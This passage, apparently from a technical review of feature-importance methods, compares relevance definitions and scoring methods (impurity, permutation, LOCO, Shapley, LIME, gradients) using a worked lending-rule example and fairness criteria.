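Excess error is the difference between a trained model's error and the lowest error possible with the same features. Suppose that the best predictors have errors of 0.10 with the feature and 0.15 without it, while the trained models have errors of 0.12 and 0.20. The feature's intrinsic importance is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05, and its extrinsic importance is 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08. The difference of 0.03 comes from the training rather than the feature's information. In simulations by Zhao and Williamson, the two measures agreed most closely when the type of model suited the process that generated the data. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also distinguishes the importance that a fitted model induces from the estimate of that importance on a finite sample, which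 adds another source of error.

A model can even depend on a feature that is unrelated to the outcome. Ewald and colleagues construct a model that computes x₁ − x₂ from two identical features, both unrelated to the outcome and unnecessary for the best prediction. The output is always zero on real data, but the function depends on both features, and replacing x₁ with its value from another case changes the output.

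The distinction also matters with real data. Raskutti and colleagues trained a random forest to distinguish two types of tumour in 461 samples, using 300 molecular features. The predicted probability changes steeply with the level of a protein called beta-catenin, and a measure of functional relevance gave this protein a high score. A method for detecting conditional relevance detected no contribution beyond that of the other 299 features. It could have missed a small contribution, because many features overlap and there are few samples.

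When the goal is to explain or influence a model's output, feature relevance should be measured with respect to the model. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) supports this with an experiment on loan data. The experiment ranks each applicant's features in two ways, one of which gives credit only to features that the model uses, and then sets the top features to their average values, one after another. Following the ranking restricted to features the model uses lowered the predicted risk of default significantly more. But a lower predicted risk doesn't mean that the applicant has become more likely to repay, which depends on causes in the world.

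*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in the documentation of SHAP, a program for computing relevance scores, gives the example of a model that predicts whether customers will renew a subscription. The number of bugs a customer has reported is among the model's three most important features. *Prediction v.s. causal inference*, a set of notes on the same case, offers the explanation that customers who need the product most also use it most, so they run into more bugs and are more likely to renew. The company has no measure of this need.

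Suppose that half of the customers have a strong need for the product, and that 80% of them report bugs and 90% renew. Of the other half, 20% report bugs and 50% renew. Within each half, reporting a bug makes no difference to renewal. Of the customers who report bugs, 80% have a strong need, so their renewal rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. For customers who report none, it is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%. A model that estimates the probability of renewal without data on need should use bug reports, which are functionally, marginally and conditionally relevant. But bug reports are causally irrelevant, because if the company added bugs until every customer reported one, the overall renewal rate would stay at 70% (assuming that the bugs did not drive anyone away).

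*Feature salience* (2026) notes that models typically cannot show whether a feature causes the outcome, results from it or shares a hidden cause with it, and leaves that judgement to experts on the subject. Better training on the same data would not reveal which of these is true.

*Feature salience* also criticises relevance scores for crediting suppressors, which are features with no association with the outcome. In an example from *cc-Shapley* (2026), carbohydrate intake is uninformative by itself but becomes relevant once a glucose value is known, presumably because it helps account for a recent meal's effect on the reading. Crediting intake is a mistake if the score is meant to identify causes, but reasonable if it is meant to describe a model that uses intake to correct the glucose value. Rejecting every feature without a marginal association would also eliminate S from the routing rule.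 *cc-Shapley* proposes a causal score that is zero for uninformative features, but the general result assumes faithfulness, which rules out causal effects that cancel exactly, as those of S do in the routing rule.

### When the definitions agree

Raskutti and colleagues prove that functional and conditional irrelevance coincide if the outcome is an exact function of the features and no feature is redundant. For yes-or-no features, it is enough that every combination of values can occur. The original routing rule meets this condition, but the version with the copy does not. Their counterexample also uses identical features, X₁ and X₂. The model computes their average, so the function depends on both, but each is conditionally irrelevant given the other.

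The agreement can hold even when the outcome is noisy. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, show that it holds if the outcome is a function of the features plus independent noise, or if there are two classes and the function determines the probability of each. They also assume that no feature is an exact function of the others. The agreement fails if one feature sets the average outcome and another sets only its spread, because the function for the average does not depend on the second feature, although that feature carries information about the outcome.

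Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose that every importance measure be zero exactly when a feature is conditionally irrelevant. This is sensible for a scientist who wants to know which variables carry unique information, but less suitable for an auditor, who needs to know that a deployed model reads column I even if another column contains the same data.

Risk-based and conditional irrelevance agree if the family of models is rich enough and the loss rewards accurate probabilities. They can disagree if the family is too narrow, as an example from Raskutti and colleagues shows. Let X₁ lie between −1 and 1, and let X₂ and the outcome both equal the square of X₁. X₂ is conditionally irrelevant because X₁ determines it, but a linear model cannot square X₁, so removing X₂ raises its error. A conditionally relevant feature may also fail to help a narrow model. *Wrappers for feature subset selection*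 (Kohavi and John, 1997) gives an example in which the class is positive when X₁ and X₂ both hold or X₃ holds. All three features are conditionally relevant, but a model that can only join conditions with "and" does best with X₃ alone, at 87.5% accuracy.

The loss also matters. In the renewal example, both 82% and 58% are above one half, so the best yes-or-no prediction is "renew" for every customer. The error is 30% with or without bug reports, even though the reports change the probability of renewal. Kohavi and John describe a strongly relevant feature as one whose removal makes an optimal classifier less accurate, which is not quite right here.

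Marginal and causal irrelevance coincide when a feature's values are random, as in a randomised experiment, so S has the same status under both definitions in the independent population. Without randomisation, they can differ. In one of the simulations by Raskutti and colleagues, the features are noisy effects of hidden causes, so they are relevant in every sense except the causal one. A feature can also be causally relevant without being conditionally relevant. If X determines M and M determines Y, changing X changes Y, but anyone who knows M learns nothing more about Y from X.

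If the features are independent, a conditionally irrelevant feature is also marginally irrelevant, but a marginally irrelevant feature can still be conditionally relevant. The standard example is an outcome that is positive when exactly one of two fair coins shows heads. Neither coin is informative by itself, but together they determine the outcome.

### One lending rule, several fairness verdicts

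Raskutti and colleagues use fairness to show why the choice of definition matters. Many fairness criteria require a protected attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, to be irrelevant to a model's predictions, but the kind of irrelevance varies between criteria. Suppose the law protected employment status, so the lender had to treat applicants fairly with respect to S.

| Fairness criterion | Kind of irrelevance required | Routing rule |
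|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | marginal | passes |
| Equalised odds | conditional on the true outcome | passes |
| Individual fairness | local functional | fails |
| Counterfactual fairness | causal | passes by the formula |

The rule satisfies demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates, because it approves 50% of each group. Equalised odds requires equal approval rates among people with the same true outcome. The rule satisfies this trivially because the example treats the rule's own decisions as the true outcomes. Individual fairness requires similar people to get similar decisions. The rule fails this test because two applicants with a high income and no guarantor get opposite decisions if only one of them has a salary. Changing only employment status would change the decision for half of all applicants.

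It is doubtful that the rule is counterfactually fair. Raskutti and colleagues express this criterion with their causal formula, which the rule satisfies because the gains and losses cancel. But counterfactual fairness usually requires that each individual would have received the same decision with a different attribute. Half of the applicants would have received a different one, and equal totals do not help an applicant who was refused for lack of a salary.

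A lender could also leave S out of the model and rely on a proxy. Raskutti and colleagues describe a test for proxies that a feature fails if it carries information about the protected attribute beyond what the other features contain. In a realistic population, salaried people would be more likely to have an income above the bar, so the feature I would fail. But if the database also contained the copy C, both columns would pass, because neither would add information about employment status to the other. The auditor would have to test the two columns together to find the proxy.

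## How relevance scores are computed

A definition of irrelevance determines when a feature's score should be zero, but to rank features, a method must also score the relevant ones. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), a guide from the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), distinguishes methods by how they remove a feature's information and how they compare performance before and after. Some shuffle the feature's values, some retrain the model without it, and some average over the values it could have had. The routing rule is small enough to try each of these by hand.

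### Impurity scores for trees

One long-established score applies only to trees. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, trace it to work by the statistician Leo Breiman and colleagues in 1984. It adds up how much each feature's conditions helped to separate the classes in the training data. Let p be the share of a node's training cases with the class "approve". The node's Gini impurity is 2p(1 − p), which is 0 if all cases have the same class and 0.5 if they are evenly mixed. The impurity score of feature j is

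Σ (share of all cases that reach the node) × (impurity at the node − average impurity of its two children),

where the sum runs over all nodes that test j, and the average weights each child by its number of cases.

At the root of the four-leaf tree, the rule approves half of the applicants, so the impurity is 0.5. Splitting on S leaves it at 0.5 on both sides, so S scores 0. The condition on I applies to half of the applicants and lowers their impurity from 0.5 to 0, so I scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. G scores 0.25 in the same way.

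The six-leaf tree, which tests I, then S, then G, computes the same function, but its features have different scores. The split on I lowers the impurity from 0.5 to 0.375, so I scores 0.125. The two conditions on S each apply to half of the applicants and lower the impurity from 0.375 to 0.25, so S scores 2 × 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.125. The two conditions on G each apply to a quarter of the applicants and lower the impurity from 0.5 to 0, so G scores 2 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.25.

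CART could also have broken the tie at the second step by testing G before S. This would produce another six-leaf tree for the same function, with scores of 0.25 for S and 0.125 each for I and G. Salary therefore ranks last, joint last or first, depending on which of the three equivalent trees the developer has.

The condition at the bottom of a path tends to get the credit for a joint effect, because the classes only separate there. Lundberg and colleagues show that this can lower a feature's score even as its effect grows. They compare two small trees that predict a person's risk from fever and cough, with equal numbers of people in each of the four combinations of symptoms. The first tree tests fever first and predicts 80 for people with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. The second tests cough first and adds 10 to the first tree's prediction for everyone with a cough. Because the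 outputs are numerical, squared error replaces Gini impurity. With one person per group, cough accounts for 3,200 of the total reduction of 4,800 in the first tree, but only 2,500 of 5,700 in the second, even though its effect on the prediction is larger there.

Impurity scores do not match any of the definitions of irrelevance. S is functionally relevant and marginally irrelevant whichever tree represents the rule, but its score can be zero or the highest of the three, depending on the tree. The scores take little extra computation because training has already produced everything they need, but they only describe how one tree sorted its training data.

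### Shuffling a feature

The permutation score works for any model. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, trace it to Breiman's random forests of 2001 and give it a general definition. An analyst first measures the model's error, then shuffles one feature's values across the cases, and measures the error again without retraining. Formally, the score is

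E[L(Y, π(X′ⱼ, X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, π(X))],

where L is the loss and X′ⱼ is the value of feature j from another case drawn at random. Shuffling keeps the feature's overall distribution but destroys its connection with the outcome and with the other features, which can produce unrealistic inputs if features are correlated.

In the routing rule, shuffling S gives half the applicants a different salary answer. This changes the decision only if I and G differ, as they do for half of them, so the error rises from 0 to 0.25. Shuffling I also changes half the answers, but affects the decision only for the salaried half of applicants, so I scores 0.25. By the same argument, G also scores 0.25.

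Fisher and colleagues divide the error after scrambling by the original error instead of subtracting one from the other. A ratio of 2 means the error doubles when the feature is scrambled, and a ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature. The ratio is undefined for the routing rule because the original error is zero.

A positive permutation score shows that this model relies on the feature, but it does not show that the feature is associated with the outcome. S scores 0.25 even though, on its own, it is not associated with the outcome. Ewald and colleagues prove that a nonzero score implies such an association if the feature is independent of the others among cases with the same outcome. That condition fails here because all approved applicants with a salary have a high income, but half of those without a salary do not. They also recommend computing the score on held-out data,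 because even random noise features can look important on training data.

The method takes fairly little compute because it needs only one extra round of predictions for each shuffle of each feature, though careful analysts average over several shuffles. MCML reports that the method has recently gone out of fashion, but lists several software packages that offer it, including the popular library scikit-learn.

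### Leaving a feature out and retraining

Instead of scrambling a feature, a developer can delete its column, train a new model and compare the errors. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, introduced this method as leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO ("covariate" is a statistician's word for a feature). The score is

E[L(Y, π₋ⱼ(X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, π(X))],

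where π₋ⱼ is the model retrained without feature j. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) uses the same formula and describes the usual way to estimate it, which is to train both models on one sample and compare their errors on another.

If training finds the best available model each time, this score equals the risk-based relevance from the previous section, which is 0.25 for each feature of the routing rule.

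The LOCO and permutation scores are equal here only because of the makeup of the population. Suppose instead that 90% of applicants have a salary. Shuffling S then changes 18% of the salary answers, and half of those changes affect the decision, so the permutation score for S is 0.09. A model retrained without S can do better by treating everyone as salaried, which is wrong only for the 5% of applicants who have no salary and whose I and G differ, so the LOCO score is 0.05. Both methods score I at 0.45 and G at 0.05. Permutation therefore ranks salary above the guarantor, while LOCO ranks them equally, even though the features are still independent.

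The two methods differ even more when the database also contains C, the copy of the income column. The permutation score of I is still 0.25, but its LOCO score falls to zero. Permutation is suited to studying a deployed model, while LOCO can help decide which data are worth collecting. LOCO also takes more computation, since a classifier with 100 features requires 100 additional training runs.

### Shapley scores

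The scores so far describe a model's behaviour over a population. A Shapley score concerns a single prediction, although analysts often average these scores over many predictions. Lloyd Shapley proposed the score in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) popularised it for machine learning under the name SHAP, which divides a prediction among the model's features.

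The calculation starts from a value function v(T), the model's average output when one knows only the features in a set T. Here the output is 1 for "approve" and 0 for "decline", so v(T) is an approval rate. With m features in a set N, the Shapley score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|T|! (m − |T| − 1)! / m!] × [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)],

where the sum runs over all sets T that do not contain i. The second bracket is the change in average output when i becomes known. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in T come before i.

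Take the applicant with a salary, a high income and a guarantor. The approval rates among people who share the known features are:

| Known features | none | S | I | G | S, I | S, G | I, G | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

Three features can become known in six orders. Each row of the next table covers one order and shows how much the approval rate changes when each feature becomes known.

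| Order | S | I | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, I, G | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| S, G, I | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| I, S, G | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| I, G, S | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| G, S, I | −1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| G, I, S | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| **Average** | **0** | **3/8** | **1/8** |

The formula gives the same result without listing the orders. For I, the score is 1/3 × 1/4 + 1/6 × 1/2 + 1/6 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 3/8, where the four terms correspond to already knowing neither of the other features, only S, only G, and both. The base rate and the scores add up to the prediction: 1/2 + 0 + 3/8 + 1/8 = 1.

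S scores zero because its positive and negative contributions cancel. Learning that the applicant has a salary helps if we already know they have a high income, because they then don't need a guarantor. It hurts if we know only that they have a guarantor, because the guarantor no longer counts. The guarantor gets a score of 1/8, although the lender's tree never checks for one when the applicant has a salary. Researchers in formal explainability object to Shapley scores partly because of such results.

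The main argument for Shapley scores is mathematical. Lundberg and colleagues list three desirable properties: the scores add up to the prediction, missing features get a score of zero, and a feature's score never falls when its effect on the model grows. For a given value function, only the Shapley formula has all three. They also showed 34 people the first fever-and-cough tree and asked them to divide the increase from an average risk of 20 to a risk of 80 between the symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which matches the Shapley scores. This is mild support at best, because the symptoms play symmetrical roles in this model and most people would probably divide any such case equally.

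Uniqueness also leaves open the choice of value function. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes three common ways to fill in the features outside T. One can use the values of a fixed reference case, draw values from the population regardless of the known features, or draw them from people who share the known features. The last two agree if the features are independent, as they are here. Using a reference case can change the ranking. If missing features take the values of an applicant with no salary, a low income and no guarantor, the applicant above gets 0 for S and 1/2 each for I and G, so income no longer ranks above the guarantor, although the model and the applicant are the same.

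### From local scores to a global ranking

Analysts usually rank features for the whole model by computing Shapley scores for many cases and averaging the absolute values for each feature. The table shows the scores for all eight applicants under the routing rule, with the average approval rate of 1/2 as the baseline.

| S | I | G | Decision | Score of S | Score of I | Score of G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
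| 0 | 0 | 0 | decline | 0 | −1/8 | −3/8 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | approve | 1/4 | −1/8 | 3/8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | decline | −1/4 | 1/8 | −3/8 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | approve | 0 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | decline | 0 | −3/8 | −1/8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | decline | −1/4 | −3/8 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | approve | 1/4 | 3/8 | −1/8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | approve | 0 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| **Mean absolute score** | | | | **0.125** | **0.25** | **0.25** |

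The signed scores in each column add up to zero, so analysts drop the signs before averaging. The column for I contains 3/8 for salaried applicants and 1/8 for the others, which means that income matters more for salaried applicants, but the global score of 0.25 does not show this difference.

Ewald and colleagues describe an alternative called SAGE, which applies the Shapley formula to the model's performance instead of its output. The value of a set of features is how much knowing them reduces the expected loss. With squared error, the features of the routing rule together reduce the loss by 0.25, of which SAGE attributes about 0.063 to S and 0.094 each to I and G. The mean absolute scores rank the features in the same order. Computing SAGE values requires the true outcomes, whereas the mean absolute score requires only the model's outputs and would be just as large for a model whose predictions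 were all wrong.

In theory, a ranking built from Shapley scores can also be unreliable. A common test of a local ranking adds the features one by one, starting with the highest-ranked, and measures how quickly the prediction rises, then removes them in the same order and measures how quickly it falls. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, relate this test to the task of finding a set of features that gives a high output while the remaining features give a low one. They prove that for any scores computed linearly from the value function, including Shapley scores, there are pairs of feature sets for which the scores do not reliably show which set is better, because m scores summarise 2ᵐ values of v. This is a worst-case result, and for the applicant with all three features, the Shapley order of I, G and S correctly puts the pair of income and guarantor on top.

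### The cost of Shapley scores

The number of feature subsets grows from eight for three features to about 10³⁰ for 100. Computing exact Shapley scores for neural networks is #P-hard, so there is probably no efficient general algorithm, and analysts rely on approximations. For trees, however, exact scores can be computed efficiently. A direct calculation for an ensemble of T trees takes on the order of T·L·2ᵐ steps, where L is the largest number of leaves in a tree and m is the number of features. Lundberg and colleagues reduced this to T·L·D², where D is the maximum depth. Their algorithm, TreeSHAP, goes through each tree once and tracks what proportion of the feature subsets of each size would reach each leaf, so it doesn't need to list the subsets. For 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 features, it explained a prediction in 0.08 seconds.

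Relevance scores take longer to compute for deeper trees. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports tests on text-classification ensembles with 24,000 to 181,000 leaves and depths of up to 100. TreeSHAP took 27 milliseconds to 1.7 seconds per case. Linear TreeSHAP, a later algorithm, took 7 to 87 milliseconds, but Li and colleagues found that its numerical errors could be up to 10¹⁵ times larger than those of their own method.

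*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) avoids this trade-off by writing the Shapley score as an average over a probability, p. Suppose that each of the other features becomes known independently with probability p. For the applicant with all three features, learning about income then raises the approval rate by (1 + p)/4 on average. This increase is 1/4 when no other feature is known and 1/2 when all the others are. Averaging it over all p between 0 and 1 gives the Shapley score, 3/8. For any tree, the expression for the increase is a polynomial in p, so a computer can find its average from a few values of p. Wettenstein and colleagues found that eight values were enough in practice, even for deep trees. Their program ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on ordinary processors. The release notes *3.3.0 (Jun 17, 2026)* for XGBoost, a popular program for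 training tree ensembles, list it as the new default implementation.

These algorithms estimate the effect of missing features from the number of training cases that went down each branch. This is fast, but it makes the scores depend on the tree's structure. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) presents two trees that compute the same function but produce different feature rankings. In an example from *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024), a feature's score is positive for one tree and negative for an equivalent tree.

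The two trees for the routing rule can also have different Shapley scores. Their scores are identical in the original population, because every condition splits the applicants evenly. But suppose three quarters of salaried applicants have a high income, compared with one quarter of the others. If only a high income is known, the four-leaf tree averages over the even split on salary at its root and gives an approval rate of 0.75. The six-leaf tree first follows the branch for high incomes, where three quarters of the applicants have a salary, and gives 0.875. For the applicant with all three features, the score of S is about +0.06 in the four-leaf tree and −0.08 in the six-leaf tree.

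Drawing the missing values from a background dataset avoids this dependence, but it used to be slow. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) describes an algorithm that computed such scores for 3 million cases, with 5 million background cases and 127 features, in 162 seconds on a CPU and 16 seconds on a GPU. The best earlier method needed 44 minutes.

Even exactly computed scores are not necessarily robust, because a tree's leaf values are estimated from data. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the scores can move if a few cases of unknown class join the leaves while the tree's structure stays fixed. With the eight applicants as training data, each leaf of the four-leaf tree contains two people. If one more person of unknown class joined the leaf for salaried applicants with a high income, its approval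 rate could be between 2/3 and 1. For the applicant with all three features, the score of S could then be between −0.125 and 0.

### Linear approximation and gradients

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, takes a different approach to explaining a single prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed fitting a simple surrogate that imitates the model near the case in question. LIME first describes the case by parts that a person can recognise, such as the words in a text or patches of an image. It removes random parts to create variations of the case, asks the model to classify them, and gives more weight to variations that are closer to the original. Finally, it fits a linear model to the answers and reports the largest coefficients. In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

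Σ w(z) × (π(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with w(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).

Here x is the original case, z is a variation of it, D is the distance between them, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on the number of features. The width σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.

If all eight applicants have equal weight, the best linear fit to the routing rule is 0.5 × I + 0.5 × G. The coefficient for salary (S) is 0 because its positive and negative effects cancel. The fit is correct when I and G agree but gives 0.5 when they differ, so it explains only half of the variance in the decisions.

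A local fit gives different coefficients. For the applicant with all three features, if D² is the number of changed answers and σ is set so that each changed answer divides the weight by three, the coefficients are 0 for S, 0.75 for I and 0.25 for G. As σ shrinks towards zero, they approach 0, 1 and 0, because a small neighbourhood contains almost only salaried applicants, for whom income alone decides. The width of the neighbourhood therefore determines whether income and guarantor get equal or very different coefficients, while the coefficient for this applicant's salary is 0 at every width.

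Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear surrogate may not be faithful if the model is highly non-linear even near the case, and suggest measuring its fidelity on the variations. A rough fit can still be useful if it shows which features matter. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

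LIME needs many predictions from a model but no access to its internals. With 5,000 variations, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, while a large image classifier took about ten minutes. To show how a model behaves overall, they explain a small set of varied cases. Sarpong and Commey point out that a weighted linear fit can also reproduce Shapley scores exactly. The two methods are therefore similar, and differ mainly in the weights and in how they treat missing features.

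For neural networks, software can also compute gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each feature. Raskutti and colleagues associate these methods with functional relevance, since a gradient describes the model's function regardless of the population. The three-node network for the routing rule has abrupt thresholds, so its gradients are zero almost everywhere. The smooth formula S × I + (1 − S) × G gives the same decisions, and its gradients for the applicant with all three features are 0 for S, 1 for I and 0 for G. A popular variant, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradients along a straight line from a reference case to the actual one and multiplies each average by the change in that feature. If the reference is an applicant with no salary, a low income and no guarantor, the scores are 0, 1/2 and 1/2, which add up to the difference between the two outputs. Like Shapley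 scores, these scores depend on the choice of reference.

### Different rankings of the same model

The table lists the global scores for the routing rule in the original population. The rows use different units, so only the order within each row is meaningful.

| Method | S | I | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Leaving out and retraining | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mean absolute Shapley | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
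| Gini impurity, four-leaf tree | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gini impurity, six-leaf tree (I, S, G) | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Linear fit with equal weights | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Salary is at the root of the clearest tree for this rule, so the lender checks it for every applicant, and a model without it would make the wrong decision for a quarter of them. Yet salary comes last in the Shapley ranking and scores zero in two other rows. These scores are calculated correctly. Salary has no effect on average and only determines which other feature matters. The linear fit measures only average effects, and the impurity score counts only the split that finally separates the classes. Salary comes last in the Shapley ranking because the formula divides each joint effect equally between the features involved, and I and G also have average effects of their own.

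Methods also give different results for models trained on real data. Ewald and colleagues trained a random forest to predict the number of bikes rented per day, using 731 days of records and 12 features such as the weather and the season. The forest explained 90% of the variance in test data. They then ranked its features by permutation and by LOCO. Both methods placed temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the records among the six most important features, but in different orders, so an analyst would get a different answer from each about what matters most for bike rentals.

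Ewald and colleagues explain the conflict by noting that the methods measure different things. A high LOCO score indicates that a feature, such as temperature or season, contributes information that the other features cannot replace. A feature can get a high permutation score even if it shares most of its information with others, because the forest is not retrained to use those others instead. This seems plausible for weather data, in which temperature, season and month overlap heavily. However, this interpretation of LOCO assumes that both the original and the retrained forest predict as well as possible, which default settings do not guarantee.

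A simulation in the same work shows the difference more clearly because the source of the outcome is known. The outcome depends on two features, X₄ and X₅, and on their product, while X₃ is almost identical to X₄. For a random forest trained on these data, permutation identified both X₄ and X₅ as relevant, but LOCO identified only X₅. Ewald and colleagues consider LOCO's result correct for conditional relevance. X₄ still contains a little information of its own, since X₃ is not a perfect copy, but very little compared with X₅.

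Local scores conflict too. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. According to Ewald and colleagues, the same researchers asked practitioners how they chose between methods, and most relied on superficial criteria, such as the year of publication or whether the result matched their expectations. Relying on expectations is particularly risky, because someone who picks the ranking that looks right will rarely learn anything unexpected about the model.

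Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report local scores, including the value function and the reference case. By that standard, saying that "income matters more than the guarantor" in the routing rule would be incomplete. For an applicant with all three features, the claim is true if the Shapley calculation averages over the whole population, but false if it starts from an applicant with none of them.

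## What a ranking reveals about the mechanism and what it leaves out

Methods may rank features differently, but a nonzero permutation score still shows that the model uses a feature. Shuffling changes only that feature's column, so if the error changes, the shuffled column must have changed at least one prediction. This holds for any deterministic model, even if the features are correlated. A nonzero score on held-out cases also shows that the feature affects the model's performance on new data, not just its fit to the training examples.

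Knowing that a model uses a feature, even without knowing how, is enough to catch some serious faults. Suppose a model of loan repayment has a large score for the number of reminder letters sent. The lender sends these letters only after a missed payment, so the outcome has leaked into the data, and the model will do badly on new applicants, who have no letters yet. A large score for ethnicity would show that the model uses a feature that the law may forbid. A large score for the application number would show that it uses a feature that should have no bearing on repayment, much like the message headers that LIME highlighted in the classifier examined by Ribeiro and colleagues.

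A score of zero supports a much weaker conclusion. Suppose a model predicts repayment for everyone above the income bar and default for everyone below it, but half of each group actually repays. The model's error is 50% before shuffling and averages 50% after, so income scores zero although it determines every prediction. Leaving a feature out and retraining also gives zero to an income column that has an exact copy, and the impurity score gives zero to salary in the four-leaf tree, where salary is the first condition. The mean absolute Shapley score is safer because, if the features are independent and the average covers every possible combination, it is zero only for a feature that never changes the output. An auditor who wants to show that a model ignores a feature should look for changed predictions instead of changed errors, and even then can rarely test every combination.

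### Counting the rules that share a score

For small yes-or-no rules, we can count how many rules have the same scores. Two yes-or-no inputs, A and B, have four combinations, and a rule assigns "yes" or "no" to each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 rules. Two are constant, four depend on only one input, and the other ten depend on both.

If, as before, the inputs are independent, each is true half the time, and the rule's own outputs count as correct, then shuffling an input changes its value in half the cases. The input's permutation score is therefore half the share of cases in which changing that input alone would change the output.

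| Rules | Number of rules | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| always yes; always no | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A; not A | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B; not B | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| AND, OR and six variants | 8 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A and B differ; A and B agree | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each of the eight rules in the fourth row gives one combination a different answer from the other three. For AND, that combination is "both true", and for OR it is "both false". Changing A affects the output only when B has the value it takes in that combination, which happens half the time, so A scores 0.25, and B does too for the same reason.

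The eight rules include exact opposites. One lender could approve everyone who has a salary or a guarantor, and another could approve only people who have neither. They would disagree about every applicant, yet their models would have identical scores. A ranking contains even less information than the scores, because A and B are tied in all ten rules that depend on both.

Three inputs allow 256 rules, of which 218 depend on all three. The routing rule has permutation scores of 0.25 for S, I and G. The voting rule has the same scores, because changing one vote alters the result only if the other two votes differ, which happens half the time. In total, 64 rules share these scores, including one that approves an applicant only if all three answers are the same.

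Even if we also know that the rule approves half of all applicants, 32 candidates remain. In 24 of them, one feature selects which of the other two determines the outcome, and each of the three features is the selector in eight rules. The other eight rules take a majority vote, some with answers reversed so that, for example, having no guarantor counts as a vote for approval. The permutation scores therefore do not show whether the rule uses a selector or a vote, or which feature is the selector.

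Mean absolute Shapley scores do distinguish the two lending rules. They are 0.125, 0.25 and 0.25 for the routing rule, and 0.25 for every feature of the voting rule. But someone who saw only the routing rule's scores would probably conclude that salary matters half as much as income, and would have no reason to suspect that salary determines which test an applicant has to pass.

### Direction, thresholds and interactions

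Global scores omit the direction of an effect, as the two opposite lenders show. Signed local scores give part of it by showing whether a feature's current value raised or lowered the output compared with a baseline, but they do not show what would happen if the value changed. For an applicant with no salary, a low income and no guarantor, the Shapley score of income under the routing rule is −1/8. A higher income would not change this applicant's refusal, even though the negative score seems to suggest that it would.

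A ranking also leaves out thresholds. Suppose the lender sets the income bar so high that only a quarter of applicants clear it. Shuffling income then changes whether an applicant clears the bar for 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8 of applicants. Half of these are salaried and get a different decision, so income scores 0.1875. Income gets the same score if the bar is so low that three quarters of applicants clear it, and S and G score 0.25 in both cases. However, the lender approves 37.5% of applicants with the high bar and 62.5% with the low one.

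Scores for single features also do not separate joint effects from individual ones. All ten two-input rules that depend on both inputs have mean absolute Shapley scores of 0.25 for both A and B. So does a model that outputs the average of A and B, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Each input in that model adds a fixed amount regardless of the other, whereas the rule "A and B differ" depends entirely on the combination, like the earlier example with two coins.

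Some critics conclude that little can be learned about the world from rankings. Drawing on years of work with public agencies, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) argue in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* that feature importance is an artefact of the algorithm. It reflects how one algorithm spread its predictive capacity over the variables, and another algorithm would produce a different ranking. They add that importance is a population average, so it is a poor guide to decisions about an individual. This problem with averages also affects the routing rule, where a single global score for the guarantor covers applicants with and without a salary. The argument about algorithms is a sound warning against treating a model's ranking as a ranking of causes, but it would go too far as a general dismissal of rankings, since a leaked feature with a high score is a real fault in the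 model.

### The function and the computation

Direction, thresholds and interactions are properties of a model's function π, but the order in which the model applies its tests is not. "Mechanism" can therefore mean either the relationship between inputs and outputs or the internal computation that produces it. Two models can have the same input-output relationship but compute it differently.

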